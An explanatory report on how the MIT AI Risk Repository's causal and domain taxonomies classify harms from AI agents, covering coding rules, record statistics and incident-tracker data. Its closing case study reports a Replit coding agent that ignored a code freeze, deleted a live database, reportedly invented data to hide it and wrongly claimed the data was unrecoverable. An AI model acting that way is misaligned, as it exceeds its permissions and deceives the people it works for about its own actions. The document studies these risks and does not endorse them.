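# How the MIT AI Risk Repository Classifies Harms from Autonomous AI Agents

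## The repository and its coding rules

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of the risks that published frameworks attribute to artificial intelligence. Researchers at MIT FutureTech released it in August 2024 with colleagues from the University of Queensland and elsewhere, and they have enlarged it three times since. Each row, called a risk record, presents one risk as its source document describes it, with the quotation and page number. The researchers classify the records using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy covers who or what causes a risk, with what intent, and at what stage of an AI system's life. The Domain Taxonomy covers the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Coding means assigning a record to these categories by written rules. The records describe things that could happen, while a sister project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, applies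 the taxonomies to reported events.

The repository is meant to reduce confusion caused by inconsistent terms. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model leaks personal data from its training text and in another means freedom from government surveillance. An earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), found an explicit definition of "risk" in only eight of 65 documents. The team's own definition, which comes from the Society for Risk Analysis, is the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI.

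An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers in text, so most of the damage it can do depends on what a person decides to do with the answer. Agent harm is damage to people, organisations or property caused by an agent's actions, and it can happen before anyone reads the agent's output.

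A hypothetical case shows why harm from an AI agent is awkward to classify. A firm lets an agent read its mail and pay its invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's, and the agent pays it. At least four other parties contributed to the loss: the fraudster, the manager who gave the agent access to the bank account, the software company that built the agent, and the company that trained the underlying model. If a chatbot had only told the bookkeeper that the invoice looked genuine, the case would be one of bad information or of a bookkeeper who trusted a machine too much. Here nobody was misinformed, and the agent sent the money itself. Neither taxonomy defines an AI agent, so a coder has to fit such a case into categories that the team made for AI systems in general.

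### Where the records come from

The database began with a literature search on 4 April 2024. The team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". These searches, citation searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 distinct documents. Because that was too many to read, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions and puts the most promising abstracts first. They stopped once 50 records in a row had yielded nothing relevant and other conditions were met. They had picked four papers in advance as a check, and one did not turn up because a bug had left it several thousand places down the list. After a change of ranking model, it appeared among the first two. The team screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents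 in full and kept 43.

A document qualified only if it proposed its own classification of AI risks and applied across sectors and countries. The team excluded work on a single category of risk, a single sector or a very specific tool. They would probably have excluded a paper only about attacks on coding agents, for example, so the database covers such attacks only where a broader framework mentions them.

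In the first version, dated 14 August 2024, Slattery and colleagues reported 777 risks from the 43 documents. The systematic search dates from April 2024 and has not been repeated, so newer frameworks on agents are added only if somebody proposes them. Experts, authors and users of the website proposed 44 documents up to March 2025, of which 22 qualified, and another 78 up to December 2025, of which nine qualified. The 2025 preprint covers 65 documents and 1,612 risks, and the current version, Version 4, covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 on 4 December 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published a description of it on 30 March 2026. An August 2026 copy of the initiative's index of its own pages still lists December 2025 as the latest repository update.

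The December update reports about 200 new risk categories and more than 1,700 "coded risks", but the totals in the two papers differ by 113, and 1,725 is the number of risks the team extracted, whether or not it coded them. About one record in seven has no causal codes, and about one in eight has no domain code. Some of the uncoded records were too vague to classify, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Others did not describe a risk. For example, one framework listed regulation under governance without explaining how regulation would cause harm.

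### Two borrowed schemes and their revision

The team could not merge all the frameworks it had collected because they were of two kinds. Some covered how, when or why an AI system becomes dangerous, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed particular hazards and harms, such as leaks of personal data, but not their causes. The team built a taxonomy for each kind.

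Slattery and colleagues developed both taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis, a method for reviewing a body of literature. Reviewers choose an existing scheme that seems to suit their purpose and use it to code a batch of material. They then look for common themes in the material that doesn't fit, and add, redefine or rename categories before coding the next batch. They repeat this until the scheme covers all the relevant material. This is quicker than developing categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues concede in the preprint that the starting scheme influences how reviewers interpret everything that follows.

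To classify causes, the MIT team started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which it chose because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Yampolskiy combines two times, before and after deployment, with four causes to get eight paths. The causes are someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, the environment, and the system acting independently. The MIT team split these causes into two questions, one about cause and one about intent, and kept timing as a third.

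In the first trial, coders found the word "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be kinds of cause, and replaced it with "actor". They also wanted to separate risks with an ambiguous actor from risks that came from something other than people or AI, because one document mentioned aliens. They dropped this distinction in the second round. Most clearly worded risks fit one of two levels on each axis, so they kept those two levels and put everything else under "Other", including the records they had earlier coded as "both" or "unclear".

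The team also changed the label "Actor" to "Entity" after an outside reviewer objected that "Actor" confused AI agents with AI tools. The reviewer argued that when people kill people with guns, the gun is not an actor. The new label avoids this objection more than it answers it. The level "AI" now covers both a text generator that produces a slur and an agent that empties a bank account, and it leaves open whether a system is more like the gun or the person holding it.

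The team began its domain classification with *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. This taxonomy closely fits language models, the systems trained on large amounts of text that underlie chatbots. It has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Its entry on cyberattacks covers models helping to write the code for attacks that a person carries out.

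A first batch of 100 records showed that Weidinger's scheme had no category for failures and limitations of the AI system itself, for security weaknesses in it, or for races between developers and failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain for system safety and new subdomains for the other gaps. After a second batch of 100, they widened several labels and criteria to cover decisions and actions beyond producing text in reply to prompts. That revision makes it possible to code agents at all, but it stretched categories that Weidinger and colleagues had designed around a person reading text. After the remaining 577 records, the team split one subdomain of the safety domain into 7.1, for a system's behaviour, and 7.2, for its capabilities, which brought the total to 23. The 24th subdomain, 7.6 Multi-agent risks, is in the 2025 preprint and must be a later addition.

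The second draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain under system safety. They ended up in the domain for malicious actors, on the grounds that in most cases the risk comes from deliberate decisions by the humans who control the weapon. According to the preprint, such a weapon may also fail or escape control, and the harm would then go beyond misuse. Because these weapons select and attack targets by themselves, their placement is a precedent for classifying harms from autonomous agents as misuse by the people who deploy them.

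### The categories

The Causal Taxonomy has three axes with three levels each, and a coded record gets exactly one level per axis.

| Axis | Level | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction and from neither alone, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
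| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The record does not specify the intent clearly |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment of the AI |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment of the AI model |
| | Other | The risk spans both stages, or the record gives no clear time |

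The entry for Entity "Other" follows the *Patterns* article. The 2025 preprint mentioned only "some other reason" or ambiguity, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* keeps that older wording. The newer wording is an improvement for agents because it covers interaction between humans and AI, as when a person sets a task and a system carries it out badly. But the level still combines risks with two causes, risks with an unknown cause and, presumably, risks caused by neither humans nor AI. In the article, Slattery and colleagues call the division into human and AI sources a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction between the two.

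The preprint's Intent axis refers to the goal of "an entity", with no rule for whose goal counts when several parties have one. On its Timing axis, deployment means that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

The Domain Taxonomy is larger and less tidy. The table below lists all seven domains and the eleven subdomains most directly relevant to agents.

| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers |
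|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 to 1.3 | Unfair treatment of groups, toxic content, unequal performance |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information | Leaks and inferences of personal data without consent; loss of confidential information |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, toolchains and hardware that lead to unauthorised access or unsafe behaviour |
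| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread falsehoods |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Use of AI to develop cyber weapons or other weapons, or use of weapons to cause mass harm |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Use of AI to gain a personal advantage by cheating, fraud, blackmail and the like |
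| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users who trust or depend on AI systems in ways that harm them |
| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Delegation of key decisions to AI, or AI decisions that diminish human control |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 to 6.6 | Concentrated power, inequality, devalued work, competition, weak governance, environmental damage |
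| 7 Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Behaviour by a system that breaks ethical standards or goes against what people want, above all its designers and users |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offense, that increase the potential for mass harm |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions |
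| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses when several agents interact |

These numbers follow the preprint and the *Patterns* article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative swaps two of them on its website, where 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks. Without a name beside it, "4.2" could therefore refer to either fraud or the category that covers cyberattacks and weapons.

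Several definitions in the Domain Taxonomy include a cause, although MIT presents the taxonomy as a list of hazards and harms, separate from causes. The definitions of all three subdomains in domain 4 begin with "using AI systems", which implies a user with a purpose. Subdomain 3.1 requires that the system spread falsehoods inadvertently, and subdomain 7.1 requires a system that acts against people's goals. A coder choosing among these subdomains therefore often judges agency and intent a second time, outside the axes meant for those judgements.

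### The rules, and one record worked through them

A single reviewer coded the repository's records and consulted the team where that seemed useful. The rules required the reviewer to classify each risk as its source worded it, without adding an intent or interpretation. The reviewer had to code a record as "Other" on a causal axis if it fit several of the axis's levels, and assign a record that fit several subdomains to the most relevant one. The published method gives no order of precedence for choosing among subdomains.

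A simple example without an agent shows how the coding rules apply. To explain Yampolskiy's grid, Slattery and colleagues describe a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. They place this example on the path "after deployment, on purpose". The coding in the final taxonomies is this report's own, based on the definitions and done as if the example were a record in the database.

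The entity is coded as Human because the example presents a person's decision to use the model as the source of the harm, even though the model writes the fake news. The intent is Intentional because the fake news is an expected result of the person's pursuit of political gain. The timing is Post-deployment because the person is using a finished model.

The best fit among the subdomains is 4.1, Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale, which covers large-scale disinformation campaigns that aim to manipulate politics. The fit is imperfect because the example gives no scale. Domain 3, Misinformation, also concerns false content, but 3.1 covers falsehoods that a system spreads inadvertently, and the preprint's longer description of it excludes cases in which people mean to do harm. This report therefore codes the example as Human, Intentional, Post-deployment, and 4.1.

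Suppose a different framework had described the same danger as "the model generates fake news about political candidates". Under the rule of literal wording, the entity becomes AI, because the model is the only actor in the sentence. The intent becomes Other, because no goal appears. The timing can stay Post-deployment. The domain probably becomes 3.1 False or misleading information, since nothing in the sentence suggests a deliberate deceiver. The two records for this danger then match only on timing. This second coding, like the first, is this report's own.

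Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the preprint. They mention risks of bias described with the phrase "the model generates…", which implicates the AI system even though the original writers probably meant to blame developers. The argument for the rule is that a coder who corrects the source's account of who is to blame adds a personal theory to the data, and nobody can later separate that theory from what the framework contained. With literal coding, anyone can check a code against the quotation in the row. But this argument holds only when there is a single text to code. A coder learns about an incident from news reports, company statements and the victim's account, which may disagree about who is to blame.

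### What "Other" keeps and the single best fit loses

The two remaining rules deal in opposite ways with records that fit in more than one place. The preprint quotes a record according to which the software toolchain used to build large language models (LLMs) "is complex and could bring threats to the developed LLM". Its published entity code is Other, because either humans or AI could exploit the toolchain. A user who filters the Entity column for "Other" will find this record among all those for which the coders could not choose between humans and AI, and can read the quotation to see why.

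In this report's own coding, the toolchain record is easy to place in subdomain 2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, because the definition mentions software development toolchains by name. Disinformation is harder to place. In both papers, Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that belongs to both Misinformation (domain 3) and Malicious actors and misuse (domain 4), and they state that domains are not mutually exclusive. The coder must still pick one code. If the coder picks 4.1, a user who filters for domain 3 will not see the record, and nothing in the row shows that domain 3 also fit.

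The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" level that could mark the difference. Some records have a domain and no subdomain, which leaves a little room for uncertainty, but only when the possible subdomains belong to the same domain. This doesn't help with disinformation, which spans two domains.

Giving each record one domain code, with no catch-all category, has advantages. Each record counts once, so the shares of the domains can add up to a whole and give users an overview of the field. With 24 overlapping subdomains, a catch-all might also have taken in a large part of the database, which would probably lose more information than a catch-all on an axis with only two other levels. The rule therefore suits a map of the literature, but it is much less suited to investigating a particular case, because the second and third candidate subdomains may be exactly what someone needs to know.

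Suppose a framework contained the sentence "Fraudsters may trick payment agents into settling forged invoices." In this report's reading, the entity could be Human, because fraudsters are the subject of the sentence, or Other, because the harm needs both a fraudster and an agent that pays. A coder who is unsure can choose Other. Three subdomains are possible. The first is 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation, although the fraudster exploits the victim's AI system and need not have one of his own. The second is 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, because the invoice manipulates a system into unsafe behaviour. The third is 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness, because a better agent would have noticed the forgery. The remedy differs for each: pursue the fraudster, restrict what incoming mail can make the agent do, or improve the model. If the coder chooses 4.3, an engineer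 who searches 2.2 for attacks on AI systems will not find the record, and a fraud investigator who does find it will not see that the other two subdomains were considered.

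## How much of the repository concerns agents

There is no published count of the repository's records on AI agents, and neither taxonomy has a category for agents. A user can filter the database for risks that an AI system causes, or for risks that arise after deployment, but the results mix agents with chatbots, image generators and loan-scoring software. Only one subdomain, 7.6 Multi-agent risks, concerns agents by definition. It holds 3%, or roughly 40, of the records that Slattery and colleagues coded by domain in the 2025 preprint.

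The preprint's other percentages still help classify agent harms, because they show which causes risk frameworks usually give for fraud, security weaknesses or misbehaving systems. An agent harm with a different cause may not belong in the category its subject matter suggests.

### What the percentages count

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,390 of the preprint's 1,612 records by cause. The entity is an AI system in 41% of the coded records, humans in 39%, and Other in 20%. The intent is Intentional in 34%, Unintentional in 35%, and Other in 31%. The risk occurs after deployment in 62% of the records and before deployment in 13%. In the other 25%, it occurs at both stages or the timing is unclear.

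The most common combination, found in 18% of the coded records, is a human intentionally causing a risk after deployment. The next, at 15%, is an AI system unintentionally causing a risk after deployment. AI systems cause risks after deployment intentionally in another 5% of records and with no clear intent in 9%. The three AI groups together make up 29% of the records, or about 400.

The agents' share of the records could be lower or higher than 29%. It could be lower because a chatbot that answers a question with an insult also counts as an AI entity after deployment. An AI system is the entity in 82% of the records under 1.2 Exposure to toxic content and in 90% of those under 3.1 False or misleading information. By rough arithmetic from the preprint's tables, these two subdomains and 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation contain about a third of all records in which AI causes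 a risk unintentionally. The agents' share could be higher because a record about an agent can have Human or Other as its entity, for instance if the source attributes the risk to the person who gave the agent its task.

The percentages measure how source documents word risks, not how often harms occur. Slattery and colleagues note that the database does not convey the likelihood or impact of a risk. A danger produces at least one record for each framework it appears in, so one that appears in all three of the similar taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, counts at least three times. Documents that divide risks more finely also contribute more records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, nine frameworks added about 600 categories in April 2025, while another nine added about 200 that December.

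Counting documents instead of records removes some of this distortion and changes the ranking. Subdomain 4.2 (Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm) has 5% of the records but appears in 57% of the documents. Toxic content has 8% of the records and appears in 33% of the documents. Multi-agent risks appear in about three documents, or 5%.

### The usual cause in each subdomain

Slattery and colleagues also cross-tabulate the two taxonomies to show who usually causes each kind of risk and with what intent. The table covers the eleven subdomains most directly relevant to agents. The second column gives each subdomain's share of all records coded by domain, and the percentages in the last two columns are shares of the subdomain's own records.

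| Subdomain | Share of records | Usual cause | Next most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | AI, Unintentional (39%) | AI, Other (17%) |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | Human, Intentional (67%) | Other, Other (7%) |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | AI, Unintentional (66%) | AI, Other (20%) |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% | Human, Intentional (75%) | AI, Intentional (9%) |
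| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | Human, Intentional (75%) | Other, Other (9%) |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | Human, Unintentional (41%) | Other, Unintentional (16%) |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | Other, Other (32%) | Human, Unintentional (16%) |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 7% | AI, Intentional (49%) | AI, Other (17%) |
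| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | AI, Intentional (67%) | AI, Other (15%) |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | AI, Unintentional (48%) | Human, Unintentional (16%) |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | AI, Unintentional (35%) | AI, Intentional (22%) |

If a coder places an agent harm in 2.2 and gives it the causes AI and Unintentional, it will share that combination with only 6% of the records there, while 67% are coded Human and Intentional. The harm may therefore fit 2.2 poorly, though the mismatch doesn't prove that the coder made a mistake. A reader who looks in 2.2 for similar cases will mostly find descriptions of human attackers.

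The choice of entity largely determines the subdomain, as the example of the agent that pays a forged invoice shows. MIT did not code this example, so the codings here are this report's own, based on the definitions. A coder who blames the fraudster chooses Human and Intentional. That is the usual cause in both 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation and 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, but it accounts for only 1% of the records in 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness. A coder who blames the agent chooses AI and Unintentional, which is the usual cause in 7.3 but accounts for only 1% of the records in 4.3.

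The preprint gives no share for AI systems that act intentionally in subdomain 2.2 or in 4.3, which covers fraud. An agent that set out to defraud someone without being told to would have no counterpart among the fraud records, although the victim's loss would be the same.

Some of the percentages partly follow from the definitions. The definitions in domain 4 begin with "using AI systems", so a risk without a human user was unlikely to be placed there, and the 75% for fraud is weak evidence of what the frameworks' writers think about fraud. The 67% for 2.2 is more informative, since the definition covers weaknesses that "can be exploited" but does not specify by whom. The figure for 7.2 is also informative, because the definition says dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems or failure, yet in 67% of the records an AI system acts intentionally.

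The test is also weaker for some subdomains. In 7.6, unintentional AI causes are only somewhat more common than intentional ones (35% to 22%), so agents that collude on purpose hardly depart from the pattern. The subdomain's roughly 40 records come from about three documents, and one of them, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), covers only multi-agent risks. The percentages for 7.6 may therefore largely reflect one research group's wording.

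A case can match a subdomain's usual cause and still fit the subdomain poorly. Subdomain 7.3 is the largest of the 24, and the preprint's longer description of it covers four ways a system can fail: it may lack the skill for a task, meet conditions unlike those in its training, react badly to unusual inputs (including inputs from a malicious attacker), or have design errors such as missing safeguards. An agent that misreads an instruction and an agent that has far too much access to a company's files could both be coded 7.3, AI and Unintentional, even though the first needs a better model and the second needs tighter permissions.

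### Why agents are thinly covered

The literature search did not include a term for agents, so a paper on "autonomous agents" or "LLM agents" would not have appeared unless its title, abstract or keywords also mentioned AI. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the search had no term for language models either, yet they are the type of AI that the included documents specify most often.

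The rules against frameworks on a single category of risk or a very specific tool probably mattered more, because research on agent harms is often that narrow. A taxonomy of prompt injection, for example, covers one category of attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Such a taxonomy would probably be excluded however good it was.

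Most of the 65 documents that qualified were about something other than agents. In 26 of them, the writers never defined which type of AI they meant. Another 11 were about large language models, nine about generative AI, eight about general-purpose AI and four about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Besides the document on multi-agent risks, Slattery and colleagues name only two included documents that explore AI agents. Gabriel and colleagues (2024) wrote about advanced AI assistants and cover 16 of the 24 subdomains. McLean and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on the risks of AGI and cover four. Slattery's team concedes that agents may deserve more attention, but its example of a new risk from agents is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, rather than a more ordinary harm such as deleted files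 or misdirected payments.

Still, the count of two documents understates how much agent behaviour the database contains, because many framework writers describe such behaviour without using the word "agent". The preprint's descriptions of 7.1 and 7.2 include systems that resist shutdown, earn money, obtain server space, break into computers and copy themselves, all of which require acting in the world. These risks mostly concern very capable systems escaping human control. The database appears to cover agents much better when the imagined harm is catastrophic than when an ordinary company connects a language model to its email or customer database.

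One record covers such ordinary agents without separating them from other software. According to the record, external tools such as web APIs (connections through which programs use online services) "present trustworthiness and privacy issues to LLM-based applications". These applications include agents, but also chatbots that look up the weather. The published intent code is Other because the quoted sentence doesn't specify an intent.

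Version 4, the December 2025 update, improved the coverage somewhat. Going by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summaries, three of its nine new frameworks deal with systems that act:

- *Risks of AI Scientists* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) covers agents that conduct experiments on their own. It sorts the risks by the user's intent, by scientific field, such as chemistry or biology, and by the effects on nature, health and society.
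- *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 research challenges, and its subjects include language models that act as agents and failures among several agents.
- *Embodied AI* (Perlo and colleagues, 2025) is about robots and other systems that act through physical bodies.

Two more of the nine include loss of control among their risks. Two others draw on real incidents, one on 499 involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots. None of the nine seems devoted to agents that handle code, mail or money. Even if all of the roughly 200 new categories concerned agents, they would make up only about 12% of the database's 1,725 risks.

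An exact count of the records about AI agents would require reading the whole database. A search for "agent" would also find nerve agents and biological agents, which both appear in the preprint's discussion of weapons, and would miss records that use "model", "assistant" or "autonomous system" instead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has filters for causes and domains, and totals for the whole database, but no total for agents.

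### How incidents get their codes

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in its guidance for AI assistants, recommends the Incident Tracker for questions about harms that have already occurred. The Tracker takes its material from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. The public and experts submit reports, and the Collaborative reviews them. According to the Initiative's *About Us* page, the engineer Simon Mylius developed and leads the Tracker.

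A language model assigns the codes. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Tracker covers 1,600 incidents, and software from Arcola AI processes the reports. According to a description published by the AI Incident Database, the software calls Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the incident, identifies the reported harms, and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal codes. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm independently. People then spot-check the results and use the mistakes they find to improve the software. The software may have changed since the description was published.

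When MIT changes a taxonomy, the program can recode the whole collection, which would take human coders a very long time. But a language model can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of similar incidents, and a spot-check may not reveal the pattern.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows how codes of this kind are distributed across 988 incidents, fewer than the Tracker now covers. The page describes its version of the taxonomy as provisional. That version has 23 subdomains and lacks subdomain 7.6, so it has no separate category for interactions between agents. The table compares these incidents with the preprint's records. The incident percentages are calculated from the page's counts.

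| Code | Records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 41% | 71% |
| Entity: Human | 39% | 28% |
| Entity: Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent: Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Intent: Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Intent: Other | 31% | 1% |
| Timing: Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 26% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | 20% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% | under 1% |
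| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals and 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities, together | 11% | under 1% |

The page lists only the five most common subdomains, but its domain totals give an upper limit for the others. Domain 7 has 261 incidents, 253 of them in 7.3, which leaves at most eight for its other subdomains, including 7.1 and 7.2. Fraud accounts for 193 of Domain 4's 283 incidents and disinformation for 84, so at most six are left for cyberattacks and weapons. The subdomains that hold most of the frameworks' material on systems acting against people's wishes therefore have almost no incidents.

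There are several possible reasons. Such incidents may have been rare in the period covered, or the press may seldom have reported them. The model may also have put them in 7.3, which is broad enough to cover almost anything an AI system does wrong. The totals alone don't show which reason matters most, and a large share of incidents in 7.3 doesn't mean that incompetent software is the only problem.

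The model coded the entity as "Other" in only eight of 988 cases. That is suspiciously few, even though an incident usually comes with more detail than a sentence in a framework and so should need "Other" less often. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents and of two taxonomies applied to them, found that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and concluded that uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable. If that is right, the model probably coded many incidents as human or AI when their cause was unclear or shared.

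The total for Intentional is also odd. The model coded 416 incidents as Intentional, but only 281 have a human as the entity and only eight have Other, so at least 127 must be coded as both AI and Intentional. In the repository, that combination is typical of subdomains 7.1 and 7.2. At most eight of the 127 can be in those subdomains, so nearly all must be elsewhere. Some may be frauds in which a person used a deepfake (an artificial video or recording of someone), and the model coded the AI system as the entity but based the intent on the fraudster's goal. The Intent axis allows this because it has no rule for whose goal counts. If most of the 127 are like this, anyone who filters for "AI, Intentional" to find agents that acted on their own initiative would mostly find tools that did what their users wanted.

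### How far coders agree

Slattery and colleagues report how often reviewers agreed on which documents to include in the repository, but not how often coders agreed on how to classify the risks. Before screening abstracts, two reviewers separately judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21 (91%). They also agreed on all the full texts they both checked, a tenth of the total. Three people coded the risks, but only one person coded each risk, so no rate of agreement can be calculated. A single reviewer had also extracted each risk from its source. The team warns of errors and subjective bias.

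The lack of a second coder matters most where the categories overlap. Two coders would probably agree that a model's racist remark belongs in domain 1, but it is much less certain that they would agree on an agent that obeys a planted instruction, since 2.2, 4.3 and 7.3 are all defensible. There is no way to tell how many of the 9% of records in 7.3 a second coder would have placed elsewhere.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the language model's ratings of ten incidents with a consensus of human experts. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and one extra from each of the three most common. The researchers also examined which taxonomies were particularly difficult for the model. They intended the pilot as preparation for a larger study.

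On the Tracker's page for viewing individual incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. The Tracker's main page still describes a systematic validation study as not yet completed, and TIME also reported that the method had yet to be fully validated. These statements are compatible if the comparison rests on a small study. But if the experts often chose different subdomains for the same case, the tool could match their level of agreement and still be unreliable.

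Ten incidents are also too few to test the codes for agents. With one subdomain each, they can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, and a sample that represents every domain may contain one agent incident or none. In a better test, at least two people would independently code several dozen agent incidents, and agreement would be reported separately for entity, intent and subdomain. This would show whether coders disagree about what happened or about where it belongs in the taxonomy.

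### Picking out agent incidents

The Tracker offers more ways to sort incidents than the repository offers to sort risks. Its fields include the kind and severity of harm, the people affected and the alleged developer. The viewer for individual incidents lets users combine filters and shows possible causes that the model has identified. None of the fields MIT lists records whether a system acted through tools or how much freedom it had. Users can narrow the search by developer or subdomain, but must then read the reports to find incidents that involve agents.

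The field that comes closest to identifying agents records the system's primary purpose. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the most common purpose is generating deepfake videos. But a system's purpose is not enough to determine how it works. A "customer service" system could be a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that can issue refunds, and a wrong answer would cause different harm in each case. Searching the tracker for the word "agent" has the same weakness as searching the repository for it, since journalists may call the system a bot, an assistant or an AI.

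Recent incidents make agent cases harder to find, because most of the growth has been in other kinds of incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents associated with 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose clearly each year between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. (The Tracker and the preprint use the same number for fraud.) Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The rise in deepfakes could easily have hidden any increase in agent incidents during those years.

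Agent incidents can also become more numerous while their share falls. If, hypothetically, agents caused 20 of 200 incidents in one year and 40 of 800 a few years later, the number of incidents they caused would double while their share fell from 10% to 5%. Likewise, the real decline in 7.3's share does not by itself mean that the number fell.

Voluntary reporting adds a sampling bias that no coding method can remove. The initiative acknowledges this bias, whose size is unknown. A deepfake of a politician is public from the start, and the victim of a scam may go to the police or a newspaper. But when an agent deletes a company's own files, the company may be the only party that knows, and it has little reason to announce the loss. Public incidents therefore probably over-represent agents that harm outsiders or whose users complain openly. These incidents can prove that a kind of agent harm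 has happened, and a detailed report can show how, but they can't be used to work out how often it happens because nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many failures went unreported.

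## A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent made by the company Replit. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the application's live data. Nobody had attacked the system or wanted the data deleted, so the case shows how the repository classifies an agent's error.

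### What the agent did

Replit runs a browser-based platform for building software. A user describes a program in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs the code and changes the project's files and database. People call this "vibe coding" when the user leaves most of the code to the model. Lemkin blogged about using the service on 12 July, six days before he reported the deletion, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

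By Lemkin's account, the agent was working under a freeze on code and actions, which Fortune (2025) described as a measure to prevent any change to production systems. Lemkin said he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The agent ran commands on the live database anyway and, according to Fortune, deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

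When Lemkin questioned the agent, it apologized. In messages quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent said it had "panicked", run database commands without permission and destroyed all production data. Lemkin also accused it of making up reports and user data to hide what had happened, with 4,000 invented users according to two news headlines. The agent said the deleted data could not be recovered.

The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback function that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. He then tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to software blogger Jack Vanlightly. The lasting damage was probably lost time and trust.

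Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a planned mode that would let users discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. He also wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and would now have to search it. He pointed out that a one-click restore from backups already existed.

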